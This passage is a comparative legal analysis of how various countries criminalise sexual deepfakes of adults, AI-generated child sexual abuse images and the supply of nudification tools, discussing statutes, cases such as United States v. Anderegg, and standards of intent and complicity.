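Parliament closed the gap with a law that received royal assent on 18 June 2026, and most of it came into force a month later (Department of Justice Canada, *Protecting Victims Act*, 2026). The new definition adds a "visual representation" made by electronic or mechanical means, including AI, that shows an identifiable person as nude, nearly nude or engaged in explicit sexual activity (Department of Justice Canada, *Criminal Code*, 1985). The depiction must be "likely to be mistaken for a visual recording of that person", but it does not have to meet the privacy requirements that apply to genuine recordings. Parliament also added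 "nearly nude" to the definition of genuine images, so it could cover a picture like the one of the wife in her bra.

The amendment cannot apply retroactively to either acquitted man. A defendant could also argue that a video with the word "fake" across it falls outside the amendment, because nobody is likely to mistake it for a real recording.

### Ireland and Hong Kong

Ireland's Harassment, Harmful Communications and Related Offences Act 2020 avoids the problem for images of intimate body parts by covering visual representations of what is, "or purports to be", a person's genitals, buttocks, anal region or breasts. The colleague's video purports to show her breasts, so posting it falls within the Act if the man intends harm or is reckless about it. But the parts of the definition on nudity and sexual activity refer only to "the person", so the Canadian objection could still be raised about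 a fake sex scene that shows no intimate body parts.

Ireland is also unlikely to punish the man for the month he keeps the video to himself. A lesser offence covers someone who "records" an intimate image without consent, if this causes distress or seriously interferes with the victim's peace and privacy. To use it, a prosecutor would have to argue that swapping a face counts as recording.

Hong Kong law distinguishes more clearly between making and sharing. Under section 159AAE of the Crimes Ordinance, the prosecution must prove that the defendant published or threatened to publish an intimate image without consent, and that he intended to cause humiliation, alarm or distress, or knew or was reckless that this was likely (*Publication or threatened publication of intimate images without consent*, from CLIC, a public guide to Hong Kong law). CLIC's *Could a person be liable for threatening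 to disseminate "deepfake" intimate images* confirms that the offence covers deepfakes.

The limits of that offence became a public issue in 2025 through a case centred on a male University of Hong Kong student and AI-generated intimate images of women. The Star's *Should Hong Kong plug legal gaps to stamp out AI-generated porn?* (2025) reports that the images were for private use and that no dedicated law covered making them without publishing them. The Women's Foundation's *TWF 2026 Guidance on Improving Sexual Offences in HK Public Consultation* (2026), a campaign group's submission guide for a government consultation, calls for an offence of creating or possessing a sexual deepfake without consent, "even if never shared".

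The government has not committed to that. According to RTHK (2026), the security secretary, Chris Tang, answered a question about deepfakes by pointing to a proposal on sending sexual images to children and to the existing Crimes Ordinance. In its *Public Consultation on "Improving the Laws on Sexual Offences in Hong Kong"*, the Security Bureau promises an amendment bill within 2026. Li (2026) reports in *Hong Kong reviews cybercrime rules as AI offenses, deepfakes rise* that the Law Reform Commission is studying whether existing law deals adequately with crimes involving AI.

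### English law before and after the reforms

In England, the Criminal Justice and Courts Act 2015 first made it an offence to disclose a private sexual photograph or film with intent to cause distress. Parliament deliberately excluded fakes. The offence covered a genuine sexual photograph that someone had altered, but not an ordinary photograph that became sexual only through alteration. It would not have covered the man in the example, both because the video was fake and because he wanted to entertain strangers, not distress his colleague.

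The Online Safety Act 2023 replaced that offence from 31 January 2024. The new law covers an image that "shows, or appears to show" a person in an intimate state, including a computer-made image that appears to be a photograph or film. For the basic offence, the prosecution must prove that the defendant intentionally shared the image, that the person shown did not consent, and that the defendant did not reasonably believe they had consented. Motive matters only for the more serious versions, which apply if the defendant shared the image to cause alarm, distress or humiliation, or for sexual gratification. Threatening to share such an image is also an offence.

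Parliament first outlawed making a fake in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. According to the law firm Kingsley Napley (2026), the Act created offences of intentionally creating an explicit deepfake of an adult without consent and of requesting one. Ministers did not bring these offences into force until 6 February 2026 (*Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026*). Wiggin's *Non-consensual Intimate Images* (2026) attributes the decision to commence them to the controversy over Grok, the AI tool on the social network X, which people had used to produce sexualised edits of photographs.

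The man now commits an offence when he finishes the video. He would also commit an offence by asking someone else to make it, even if that person lived abroad. A defendant who proves a reasonable excuse has a defence. The provision on requests, in the part of the Sexual Offences Act 2003 headed *Sexual Offences*, requires the government to review that defence within two years. Another provision, *Purported intimate image generators*, criminalises making or supplying these tools.

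### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

The first US federal offence aimed at sexual deepfakes is in the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025. The Act calls such a deepfake a "digital forgery". This means an intimate depiction of an identifiable person, made or altered with AI or other technology, that a reasonable person viewing it as a whole could not distinguish from an authentic one. Where the person shown is an adult, the prosecution must prove that:

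- the defendant knowingly published the forgery through an online service;
- the person shown did not consent to publication;
- the person had not voluntarily exposed what the image depicts in a public or commercial setting;
- the image does not depict a matter of public concern; and
- the defendant intended the publication to cause harm, or it did cause psychological, financial or reputational harm.

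The last element does not require proof of motive, because the colleague's distress is enough. The phrase "as a whole" may help defendants who label their deepfakes, since a court could treat an on-screen label as part of what the viewer sees. The third element fits forgeries poorly, because the colleague never exposed anything. That element could matter if the person shown is an adult performer, because her lawyers would have to explain that the fake depicts something other than the work she chose to publish.

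The TAKE IT DOWN Act does not punish making a forgery. It covers threats and requires platforms to remove reported images within 48 hours, a duty that took effect in May 2026, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Klobuchar Mark One Year of TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026).

James Strahler, the Ohio man who sent fake pornographic videos to his victims' co-workers, was the first person convicted under the Act. Law360's *Ohio Man First To Be Convicted Under Anti-Revenge Porn Law* (2026) reports his guilty plea in April 2026. He used more than 100 AI models, according to the Office of Rep. María Elvira Salazar's *Rep. Salazar Marks First DOJ Conviction Under Landmark TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026). 404 Media's *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* reports that investigators found over 3,000 real and AI-generated abuse images on his devices.

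Most of his 15-year sentence must be for the cyberstalking and child-abuse counts, because the new offence of publishing a digital forgery carries at most two years if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a child. He pleaded guilty, so no court had to decide how realistic a forgery must be.

The US Department of Justice also cited the Act when it seized the domain names of websites that had published nude forgeries of famous women. American investigators shared evidence with the French authorities, who arrested someone in Nice on French charges.

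### South Korea and Germany

South Korea has gone furthest. Since 2020, its special law on sexual crimes has punished people who edit or synthesise images, video or audio of someone's face, body or voice, against that person's will, in a form that may arouse sexual desire or cause sexual shame. Because the offence covers audio, it can apply to sexual voice clones, unlike the offences in the other countries in the table. At first, prosecutors had to prove that the maker intended to distribute the material, so someone who claimed to have made it for personal use could escape conviction.

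In September 2024, after reports of Telegram groups that traded sexual deepfakes of students, teachers and soldiers, the National Assembly removed that requirement and raised the maximum sentence from five years to seven. It also made it an offence to possess, buy, store or watch such material, with up to three years in prison. Before the final vote, legislators deleted the word "knowingly" from a late draft of this offence because critics feared it would give defendants an easy excuse. Korean criminal law generally requires intent, so someone who opens a file without any idea of what it contains should still have a defence.

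German prosecutors have had to rely on offences written for other purposes. Under the Art Copyright Act of 1907, a person who distributes or publicly displays someone's likeness without consent faces up to one year in prison. A likeness can be a drawing or a montage, so the Act covers the colleague's video. Under section 201a of the criminal code, giving others access to a picture that could seriously damage the subject's reputation carries up to two years. But the section refers to a *Bildaufnahme*, a picture that someone has taken, and lawyers disagree about whether a synthetic image is one. Making the video and keeping it private probably falls outside both provisions.

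The Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the German states, proposed a new section 201b in 2024 and again in 2025. It would punish anyone who violates another person's rights by giving a third party access to a realistic digital fake of that person's appearance, behaviour or speech. The maximum sentence would be two years, or five in serious cases, including those that concern the most intimate areas of life. The proposal would also cover non-sexual fakes like the fabricated recording of the Maryland school principal. It would not cover making a fake without sharing it. In January 2026 the federal justice ministry announced that it would propose its own measures against harmful image manipulation.

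A 2024 European Union directive on violence against women requires member states to criminalise, by June 2027, producing or altering sexually explicit material that falsely appears to show a person and then making it accessible to the public, where this is likely to cause serious harm. States may also criminalise creation alone, but the directive does not require it.

### Whether private creation should be a crime

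Supporters of an offence of making sexual deepfakes usually begin with a person's control over their own sexual image. Goudsmit Samaritter argues that sexual deepfakes violate a person's autonomy and sexual integrity in the same way as secret filming, so the law should treat them alike. Someone who hides a camera in a changing room has wronged the people there even if he never shows anyone the footage. The Dutch cabinet took a similar view in a paper published by the Tweede Kamer, which calls making and keeping sexual deepfakes unacceptable even if they are not published.

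The comparison with secret filming is imperfect because a hidden camera reveals what someone's body looks like, while a deepfake reveals nothing true about the person. Goudsmit Samaritter answers that viewers respond to a realistic fake as if they had seen the person. This is convincing when the video has an audience, but less so when a man watches alone a fake he made himself. The evidence of harm she cites, such as social isolation and constant fear that images will resurface, also comes mainly from victims who know about the images. She acknowledges that the underlying research included few victims of deepfakes.

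Another argument for a making offence is that it lets the police act before a private file becomes public, which can happen in seconds through a change of mind, a stolen phone or a quarrel. Critics reply that the offence punishes everyone who makes such a file for what some of them may do. Limiting it to people who intend to share would answer this criticism, but South Korea tried that limit and abandoned it.

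The main practical objection to making it a crime to create a sexual deepfake without sharing it is that private images rarely come to light unless someone shares them or finds them by accident. Looking for them would mean searching people's phones and computers, and many of the offenders would be teenagers. In 2022 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, recommended against such an offence, but Parliament created one three years later. In Canada, the section that the 2026 bill amended still covers only publishing, distributing and similar acts, along with threats to do so, although some members of the House of Commons described the bill as a ban on creating deepfakes.

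The case for criminalising the making of sexual deepfakes has become stronger since 2022, because anyone can now produce a convincing one in moments and victims have no practical way to prevent it. The case is strongest where the maker knows the victim, as in the colleague example, and where the penalty is modest. Limiting the offence to fakes that look like photographs is also workable, since it excludes drawings and written fantasies.

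### Which mental element to require

An offence of making a sexual deepfake depends heavily on its mental element, because there may be no publication or visible harm to distinguish a criminal from someone who made a mistake. Legislatures have defined that element in several ways.

A requirement of intent to cause distress, as in England's 2015 Act, excludes people who act for amusement, money or sexual pleasure. Goudsmit Samaritter considers this intent almost impossible to prove and often absent. The requirement makes even less sense for private creation, since a man who makes a sexual video of a colleague and hides it from her is not trying to upset her. An English bill that lapsed at the 2024 election would have also covered people who acted for sexual gratification. The 2025 Act does not require proof of motive.

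The Dutch publication offence requires knowledge that publication may harm the person shown. Goudsmit Samaritter objects that this hardly limits the offence, because everyone knows that publishing a sexual image can harm someone. Read literally, the offence could even apply to a person who publishes with consent, since a willing participant may also suffer harm. She proposes requiring intent to make or share the sexual image and negligence about whether the person shown consented.

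Suppose a friend tells the man that the colleague has agreed to the video as a joke, and he believes it without asking her. Under Goudsmit Samaritter's proposal he would be guilty, because a careful person would have checked. He would probably be guilty in England too, since his belief in her consent has to be reasonable. In Canada, the offence of sharing requires knowledge or recklessness about the lack of consent, so he would be guilty only if he realised she might not have agreed and went ahead anyway.

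Negligence is easier to justify here than in most serious offences. Asking for consent takes the maker almost no effort, and a person who has never posed for a sexual image has given no reason to suppose that she would agree to a fake one. But a negligence standard is easier to justify with England's six-month maximum sentence for making an image than it would be with South Korea's seven-year maximum.

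## Generated sexual images of children and the requirement of a real child

The law on sexual deepfakes of adults depends heavily on consent, but consent is no defence to most offences involving sexual images of children. The dispute there is over whether the image must show a real child. AI can generate realistic images of children who never existed, and some laws written to punish the recording of abuse do not cover such images.

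About 77% of the AI-related offences that European states reported in a survey involved sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material, according to Peralta Gutiérrez's *Discussion Paper on Deepfakes and Criminal Law* (2026), written for the Council of Europe. Half of the states that answered knew of investigations or court cases involving AI. In the United States, the national clearing house for reports of child sexual exploitation linked about 4,700 reports to generative AI in 2023 and 400,000 in 2025, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's *Synthetic Abuse, Real Consequences*. Part of that rise may be due to a 2024 law that widened companies' duty to report.

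### Two justifications for the offences

One justification for banning sexual images of children is harm to the child depicted. The image is a permanent record of abuse, its circulation harms the child further, and demand for such images encourages more abuse. In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), the US Supreme Court relied on these points to let states ban distribution even when the material is not legally obscene. In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), it let them ban possession at home.

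Most of this reasoning does not apply if no real child exists. Some of it still applies when software puts a real girl's face on a synthetic body, because people can recognise her and she suffers when the image spreads, even though nobody abused her to make it.

The other justification is wider harm, which does not depend on the child in the image being real. Offenders may use the images to groom children, and viewing them may encourage abuse. Realistic fakes can also lead investigators to search for a child who does not exist, which takes time away from helping real ones. Research on whether viewing the images encourages abuse is inconclusive. The argument about wasted investigations does not depend on how viewers behave, but it supports a ban only on images that someone could mistake for real ones, not on drawings.

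### Laws based on a real child and laws based on appearance

| Law | Does it cover an invented child? |
|---|---|
| England and Wales, 1978 Act | Yes, if the image looks like a photograph and gives the impression of showing a child |
| Ireland, 1998 Act | Yes, if the image depicts the person as a child |
| New Zealand | Yes, if the person appears to be under 18 |
| Denmark | Only if the image is indistinguishable from real material |
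| United States, section 1466A | Yes, if the image is obscene |
| Japan | No, the statute refers to real people under 18 |
| Colombia | Not explicitly |

In England, Parliament extended the Protection of Children Act 1978 to "pseudo-photographs" in 1994, long before generative AI. A pseudo-photograph is an image that appears to be a photograph, whether made by computer graphics or in another way. If the predominant impression is that the person shown is a child, the Act treats the image as showing a child, even if some of the physical features are an adult's. Prosecutors do not have to prove whether AI produced an image (Kokolaki and Fragopoulou, 2025, *Unveiling AI's Threats to Child Protection*).

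Under English law, a pseudo-photograph must look like a photograph. In *Goodland v DPP* (2000), the High Court allowed an appeal over two pieces of photographs taped together because the result was plainly not a single photograph. Less realistic images may be "prohibited images" under the Coroners and Justice Act 2009, which covers cartoons. The maximum sentence for possessing a prohibited image is three years in prison, compared with five for a pseudo-photograph.

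Ireland's Child Trafficking and Pornography Act 1998 covers visual representations of explicit sexual activity by someone who is, or is depicted as being, a child, however they were produced. The Act expressly includes computer graphics, and the image need not look like a photograph.

Courts applying laws that require a real child must decide how much of the depicted child must be real. According to Kokolaki and Fragopoulou, the Tokyo District Court held in 2016 that a composite picture can count as child pornography only if the child shown exists.

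Appearance tests are hard to apply because an invented person has no age, so a court can only judge how old the figure looks. South Korea's Supreme Court responded in 2014 by limiting the offence to figures who clearly and undoubtedly appear to be children. In Argentina, critics say the broad word "representation" is too imprecise to satisfy the legality principle.

### US law after *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition*

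In 1996 Congress banned any image that "appears to be" of a minor engaging in sexually explicit conduct. The Supreme Court struck down the ban in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), because *Ferber* had rested on the abuse of real children and the new ban applied even where there was none. The Court also rejected each of the government's arguments about wider harm:

- **Grooming.** The government cannot ban speech fit for adults because it may reach children.
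- **Encouragement.** The government had shown only a remote connection between the images and later abuse.
- **The market for real images.** If computer images were a perfect substitute, few producers would risk prosecution by abusing real children.
- **Difficulty of proof.** The government may not suppress lawful speech as a means of suppressing unlawful speech.

The ruling left in place a neighbouring provision on pictures altered to show an identifiable minor. In *United States v. Mecham* (2020), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment does not protect such pictures, even when the body shown is an adult's.

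Congress addressed images of wholly invented children by targeting obscenity, which the First Amendment does not protect. Section 1466A of the federal criminal code, enacted in 2003, covers obscene depictions of minors, explicitly including minors who do not exist. An image is obscene if it appeals to a prurient interest by community standards, shows sexual conduct in a patently offensive way and lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. The section applies whether or not the image is realistic or made with AI. *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Hall and Carpenter, 2026) asked the Supreme Court to review a conviction under the section for a hand-drawn cartoon.

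A conviction under section 1466A, an obscenity law, does not carry all the consequences of a conviction under the child pornography statutes. The ENFORCE Act would add several of the missing consequences, including sex offender registration. The Senate passed it in December 2025, but it was still pending in the House in August 2026, according to the National Association of Attorneys General.

At least thirty states have amended their laws to cover AI-generated material. Alabama's law requires an image to be "virtually indistinguishable" from one of an actual minor, while California's covers what "appears to be" a person under 18. A state law that applied to invented children without requiring obscenity would be hard to reconcile with *Ashcroft*.

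### *United States v. Anderegg*

Steven Anderegg, a Wisconsin software engineer, is accused of using the image generator Stable Diffusion on his own laptop to make hundreds of sexual images of children and of sending some to a minor on Instagram. The government accepts that none of the images in the charges shows a real child. Prosecutors charged him under section 1466A with producing, distributing and possessing obscene images and with transferring them to a minor.

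On 25 August 2026 the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit upheld the dismissal of the possession charge. Lee (2026), in *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg*, wrote for a unanimous panel that the Supreme Court's decision in *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) controlled the result. Under *Stanley*, the government may not punish someone merely for having obscene material at home. Congress had relied on obscenity to satisfy *Ashcroft*, which brought the new offence within *Stanley*.

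The government argued that Anderegg's computer and software had moved in interstate commerce. The judges answered that the film reels in *Stanley* almost certainly had too. They also refused to limit *Stanley* to images of adults, because its reasoning was based on the privacy of the home.

That left *Osborne*, which allows a ban on home possession to protect children. The judges held that *Osborne* did not directly apply without a real child, and that *Ashcroft* had already rejected every reason the government gave for extending it. The Supreme Court had left room for stronger evidence connecting virtual images with abuse, but the government mostly repeated its arguments from 2002. A prosecutor with stronger evidence might therefore do better in a later case.

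The decision is narrow, and the other three charges stand. In *United States v. Yener* (2026), a Florida federal court refused to extend *Stanley* to AI-generated images on devices found at a diner and in a storage unit. Downloading is not protected either, because another appeals court held in *United States v. Whorley* (2008) that receiving obscene material over the internet differs from possessing it at home (Stanford CIS, 2009).

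Someone who generates an image on his own laptop has not received it from anyone, so prosecutors would have to charge him with producing it. The trial judge in *Anderegg* allowed the production charge to proceed, and the appeal did not concern that charge. Anyone who makes an image at home also possesses it there, so if courts continue to allow production charges in such cases, the right to possess the image will give its maker little practical protection.

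Two of the three judges added that they would welcome guidance from the Supreme Court. They noted that researchers had found hundreds of real abuse images in a major dataset used to train image generators, so demand for generated images might increase demand for real ones. This is a promising argument for the government because it connects generated images to real children. The government would still need to prove that training creates demand for real images, and the record in *Anderegg* contained too little evidence to decide the point.

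Commentators at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, also want the Supreme Court to revisit the subject. Calvert (2026), in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must in the Age of GenAI*, argues that the Court needs to clarify the law. Lyons (2026), in *Court Decision Shines Light on AI-Generated Child Pornography*, sees AI generation at scale as a reason to reconsider the rationales behind *Ashcroft*.

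### Almendralejo and the Danish subscription case

In 2023, boys in the Spanish town of Almendralejo used a nudification tool on social media photographs of girls they knew and shared the results in messaging groups. In July 2024, a juvenile court in Badajoz convicted 15 minors of 20 child pornography offences and 20 offences against moral integrity. It gave them a year's probation.

The images showed real girls with bodies that were not theirs. A Canadian judge acquitted a husband over a fake nude of his wife because the body was not hers. Spanish prosecutors had a stronger basis for charges, because Spanish law defines child pornography to include realistic images of a minor's sexual organs for mainly sexual purposes. The defence could still dispute whether a fake nude made as a cruel joke had that purpose. Peralta Gutiérrez notes that, despite the convictions, the case exposed difficulties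 in classifying synthetic nudes. The moral integrity offence avoids those difficulties because it punishes degrading treatment, whether or not the image is pornographic.

In the Danish case, a producer distributed AI-generated material to subscribers, and investigators found tens of thousands of synthetic images. This appears to be the case behind Operation Cumberland, in which Danish police arrested the main suspect in November 2024. Europol, the EU's police agency, announced 25 arrests in several countries in February 2025 and said that a lack of national legislation had made the investigation exceptionally difficult.

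The question in this case was whether the law covered images of children who did not exist. Under the Danish test that Kokolaki and Fragopoulou describe, the answer depends on whether each image is indistinguishable from real material. Peralta Gutiérrez does not report the charges or a verdict, so the case does not show how a Danish court resolved the question.

A law on altered images of an identifiable child would cover the Almendralejo pictures but not images of wholly invented children. An appearance test can cover both, provided its definition of a sexual image includes nudity.

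### The revised EU directive

The European Union's 2011 directive on child sexual abuse already requires member states to criminalise realistic sexual images of children, even if they show no real child. However, states may exempt a person who makes and keeps such images solely for private use, if there is no risk of dissemination and no pornographic material involving real children was used to produce them. This resembles the result in *Anderegg*, which rested on a constitutional right, but the directive lets legislatures decide whether to allow the exemption. Images from an AI generator trained on real abuse images might fall outside it, depending on whether training counts as use in production.

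The European Commission proposed a revised directive that would extend the definition of child sexual abuse material to realistic "reproductions or representations". This wording is technology-neutral and is meant to cover deepfakes and other AI-generated material. The Council and Parliament reached a provisional deal on 22 June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Agreement on EU rules to combat child sexual abuse* (2026). The European Parliament's *Combating child sexual abuse* (2026) describes new technological offences and longer limitation periods. Both institutions must still formally adopt the text, and member states must then write it into national law.

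### Whether AI created the gap

The gap comes mainly from older legal definitions. England and Ireland covered computer-made images in the 1990s, and *Ashcroft* dealt with virtual children two decades before image generators became widely available. In countries that require a real child, the offence would also fail to cover an image painted by hand.

Most of those countries can close this gap by replacing the real-child requirement with a test of whether the image appears to show a child, which need not mention AI. Congress has less freedom because a statute cannot override *Stanley* or *Ashcroft*. Even an AI-specific offence of possessing, at home, obscene images of invented children would face the objection that succeeded in *Anderegg*.

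AI has weakened some of the assumptions behind the older law. In 2002 the Supreme Court considered the difficulty of telling real images from virtual ones a poor reason for banning virtual images, but realistic fakes are now common enough to burden investigations. The Court also reasoned that perfect substitutes would drive real images off the market, which researchers can test now that such substitutes exist.

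## Criminal liability of those who make, host or supply the AI tool

The defendants in the cases so far used AI tools that other people had made. Prosecutors charged James Strahler, for example, but not the companies behind the AI platforms on his phone. A supplier who helps or encourages a user's crime can be guilty of it through complicity. Some countries also make it a separate offence to supply tools for crime.

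### The elements of complicity

To convict a supplier as an accomplice, the prosecution must prove that someone else committed a crime, that the supplier did something to help or encourage it, and that the supplier had the required mental element. Legal systems differ most on the mental element.

In England, the Supreme Court held in *R v Jogee* (2016) that an accomplice must intend to assist or encourage the crime. Foreseeing that someone might commit it is only evidence of that intent. The accomplice does not have to want the crime to happen. In *National Coal Board v Gamble* (1959), a judge gave the example of a man who knowingly sells a gun for a murder and can be an accomplice even if he cares only about his profit.

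US federal courts generally require an accomplice to take part in the crime as something he wishes to bring about, so a seller's knowledge that a customer may misuse the goods is not usually enough to make the seller an accomplice.

German courts have a special rule for ordinary business dealings. If the customer's only aim is to commit a crime and the supplier knows it, the supply counts as assistance. A supplier who only thinks misuse is possible is normally not guilty, unless he recognised such a high risk of it that he in effect made the customer's crime his own concern.

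### One tool and thousands of users

Suppose a developer sells access to a nudification tool for ten dollars a month. In his advertising, he invites customers to "undress anyone", and he has 50,000 subscribers. One subscriber uploads a photograph of a colleague, and the tool returns a fake nude image of that colleague.

In England and the Netherlands, the subscriber commits an offence by making the image. Under US federal law he commits no offence unless he publishes or threatens to publish it, so until then the developer has not helped with a federal crime. Even where making the image is an offence, prosecutors need evidence that a particular user committed it, which may be hard to find if the tool keeps no records.

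Assistance is easier to prove here than in most complicity cases because the software made the whole image. The developer of a downloadable model is somewhat less exposed to liability than someone who runs a website, because the developer may have done nothing after publishing the model, months before the user thought of making an image of a colleague, whereas the website handles each request as it arrives.

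The mental element causes the most difficulty. The developer has never heard of this subscriber or his colleague, and cannot tell whether she consented. An English court does not require him to know the details. In *R v Bainbridge* (1960), a man had bought cutting equipment that thieves later used to break into a bank, and it was enough that he knew they planned a crime of that type. But knowing that some of 50,000 people will commit an offence is different from knowing that a particular person will. The prosecution's best argument is that the developer intended to help every customer get a fake nude image, whether or not the woman consented.

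Under *People v. Lauria* (1967), a California case about a telephone answering service used by prostitutes, a court may infer a supplier's intent if the supplier has a stake in the crime, the goods have no lawful use, or sales are far larger than lawful demand could explain. The court found none of these in Lauria's case, and he was not tried. The nudification developer would find it harder to avoid trial. Some customers may use the tool on photographs of themselves, but hardly enough to explain 50,000 subscriptions, and he advertises to people who want to use it on photographs of others.

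A company that sells a general-purpose image model may enable just as many false nudes without any of the *Lauria* facts applying to it. Most of its customers want something lawful, and it earns no more from the abusive ones. Whether each supplier is complicit therefore depends on its intent rather than on how much harm its product does.

In England, a person can be liable for assisting a crime even if nobody completes it. Under section 46 of the Serious Crime Act 2007, a person commits an offence by doing something capable of assisting one or more of several offences, believing that someone will commit at least one of them. This fits the developer of a nudification tool well. However, the maximum sentence depends on the underlying offence, and making a sexual deepfake of an adult carries at most six months.

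### Offences of supplying articles for crime

Legislatures have long made it a crime in itself to supply burglars' tools or hacking software, so the prosecution does not have to prove that any customer used them.

| Offence | What the tool must be | Required state of mind | Maximum sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, article 139d(2) | A device designed or adapted mainly for hacking or a related offence | Aim that someone commits such an offence with it | 2 years, or 4 for serious forms |
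| England, Fraud Act 2006, s 7 | Any article, including software | Knowledge that it is designed or adapted for fraud, or intent that someone use it for fraud | 10 years |
| England, Computer Misuse Act 1990, s 3A(2) | Any article, including software | Belief that someone is likely to use it for a computer misuse offence | 2 years |
| England, Sexual Offences Act 2003, s 66I | A thing for use in creating false intimate images | A reasonable person would consider that it was for that use | 3 years |

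Suppliers who never meet their customers can still commit the offence of making or supplying articles for use in fraud. Tejay Fletcher ran iSpoof, a website that let subscribers disguise their telephone numbers so that their calls seemed to come from a bank. He pleaded guilty to this offence and others, and in 2023 a judge sentenced him to 13 years and four months. The offence would also cover supplying a voice-cloning service advertised to fraudsters, but not one sold to audiobook publishers, even if some customers misused it, unless the supplier intended fraud.

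Offences of this kind can expose people who make tools with both lawful and criminal uses to prosecution. In 2009, Germany's constitutional court ruled on a challenge by security professionals to a provision on hacking software. It held that the provision covers a program only if someone developed or modified it for the purpose of crime, and not merely because it is suitable for crime.

### Nudification tools in the Netherlands

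The older supply offences do not cover nudification tools, because making a false nude is neither fraud nor hacking. In the Council of Europe's *Compilation of National Responses to the CDPC-AICL Questionnaire* (2025), the Dutch government reported difficulties with nudity apps and websites, some hosted in the EU and some in the United States, and asked whether producing one could itself be a crime, given that people mostly use them maliciously.

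In Dutch law, Article 139d refers only to hacking, interception and similar offences. The general offence of preparing a crime applies only to crimes with a maximum sentence of at least eight years in prison, and the maximum for making a sexual deepfake is one year. Complicity is more likely to apply, because Dutch courts treat consciously accepting a considerable chance of a crime as a form of intent. The developer in the example could hardly deny that he had accepted such a chance, but prosecutors would still need to prove a user's offence.

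The government also suggested that developers might have trained their models on unlawfully collected material, such as child sexual abuse images or nude pictures of adults used without consent. Possessing the abuse images would be a crime, but a developer who trained a nudification tool only on lawful pornography would not commit that offence.

Although the government had raised this question, it was not considering new legislation on such apps in September 2025. It also saw no need for an offence of marketing AI systems that national or European law prohibits, saying that existing law should cover this. That is hard to reconcile with its doubt about whether making a nudification tool is a crime. Belgium also wanted no new offence for the time being, while North Macedonia favoured one.

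### The English offence

England and Wales now have an offence written for these tools. Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June 2026, makes it a crime to make, adapt, supply or offer to supply a thing for use as a "generator of purported intimate images". A "thing" includes a program, electronic information or a service, so the offence covers downloadable models as well as websites. It uses the definition of the images from the 2025 offence of making a sexual deepfake. Under *Other provision about use of, or access to, data*, in the Act that created the 2025 offence, the image must appear to be or include a photograph or film, so section 99 doesn't cover a tool that produces only drawings.

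The test of a tool's purpose is objective. It is whether a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think that the defendant had made or supplied it for that use. A developer who calls his product an art program cannot rely on the label if its advertising and default settings indicate that it is for undressing women. Unlike the fraud offence, this one does not require the prosecution to prove that the defendant knew what the tool was designed for.

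The prosecution also does not have to prove the absence of consent. The supplier has a defence if he proves that he took all reasonable steps to prevent people from using the tool without the consent of the person shown. A service that creates synthetic images for adult performers could rely on this defence if it checked that customers had uploaded pictures of themselves.

A company that hosts a customer's nudification tool commits no offence if it did not know what the tool was when the customer uploaded it and removes it promptly after finding out. Directors and managers are personally liable if their company commits the offence with their consent or connivance.

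The maximum sentence of three years is six times the maximum for a user who makes a single image. The difference is defensible because one supplier can serve thousands of users, but it also shows how little prosecutors could have achieved by charging suppliers as accomplices. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), guidance for the police, followed in October.

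Parliament has legislated more strictly on tools for making child sexual abuse images. The provision headed *Child sexual abuse image-generators* would make it an offence to possess such a tool, as well as to make or supply one. The published text marked it as prospective, meaning it had not yet taken effect.

### The EU ban

The European Union has chosen a regulatory ban on nudification apps instead of a criminal offence. It introduced the ban by amending the AI Act, its main law on AI products. CMS's *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026) reports that the amending regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, and the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) confirms that the ban has applied since 2 December.

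PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* describes an agreed text that covers systems that generate realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without explicit consent, and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The text applies to marketing a system for the purpose of creating such content, marketing one without reasonable safety measures to prevent it, and using one to create it.

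The rule on safety measures matters most for general-purpose models, because it does not depend on what the supplier intended. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* lists suitable measures such as filtering training data, training a model to refuse requests, and checking both prompts and finished images. Ireland supported the ban but, in comments published by the Council of the EU (2026), called for careful drafting to avoid unintended consequences.

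Fines under the AI Act can reach 35 million euros or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*), but nobody can go to prison under it. Peralta Gutiérrez stresses that the Act regulates the market and does not apply to individuals who use AI for purely personal purposes. A subscriber who uses an AI tool at home to turn a colleague's photograph into a nude image is therefore a matter for national criminal law.

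Nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU the day after the ban began, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). One day is too short to judge enforcement, but a fine based on turnover will not worry an anonymous operator with no office or assets in Europe.

### Taking websites offline in New York and San Francisco

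American authorities have acted against websites without first convicting anyone. In September 2026 the Manhattan District Attorney, Alvin Bragg, seized 12 domain names under a court order. His office's *Manhattan D.A.’s Office Seizes Domains Of 12 Illegal Websites* (2026) alleges that the people under investigation used AI to turn pictures of about 1,200 real people into sexual images and videos, which they published and sold through the sites.

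*Manhattan DA seizes 12 deepfake porn sites* (Lane, 2026) reports that the seizures relied on New York's offence of disseminating an intimate image, rather than on the supply of a tool. The offence is a misdemeanour with a maximum of one year in jail. Prosecutors had charged no one, and District Attorney Bragg would not say whether they would. He said he wanted to target "the infrastructure of crime", starting with the people who host the content.

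Convicting those people could be harder than seizing their domains. The offence has required intent to harm the person shown since the legislature created it in 2019. A site owner could say he wanted to make money from celebrities' images and gave no thought to hurting them. A seizure takes a site offline without resolving that argument, but the owner can reopen under another name. Bragg's office said it would keep watching for this.

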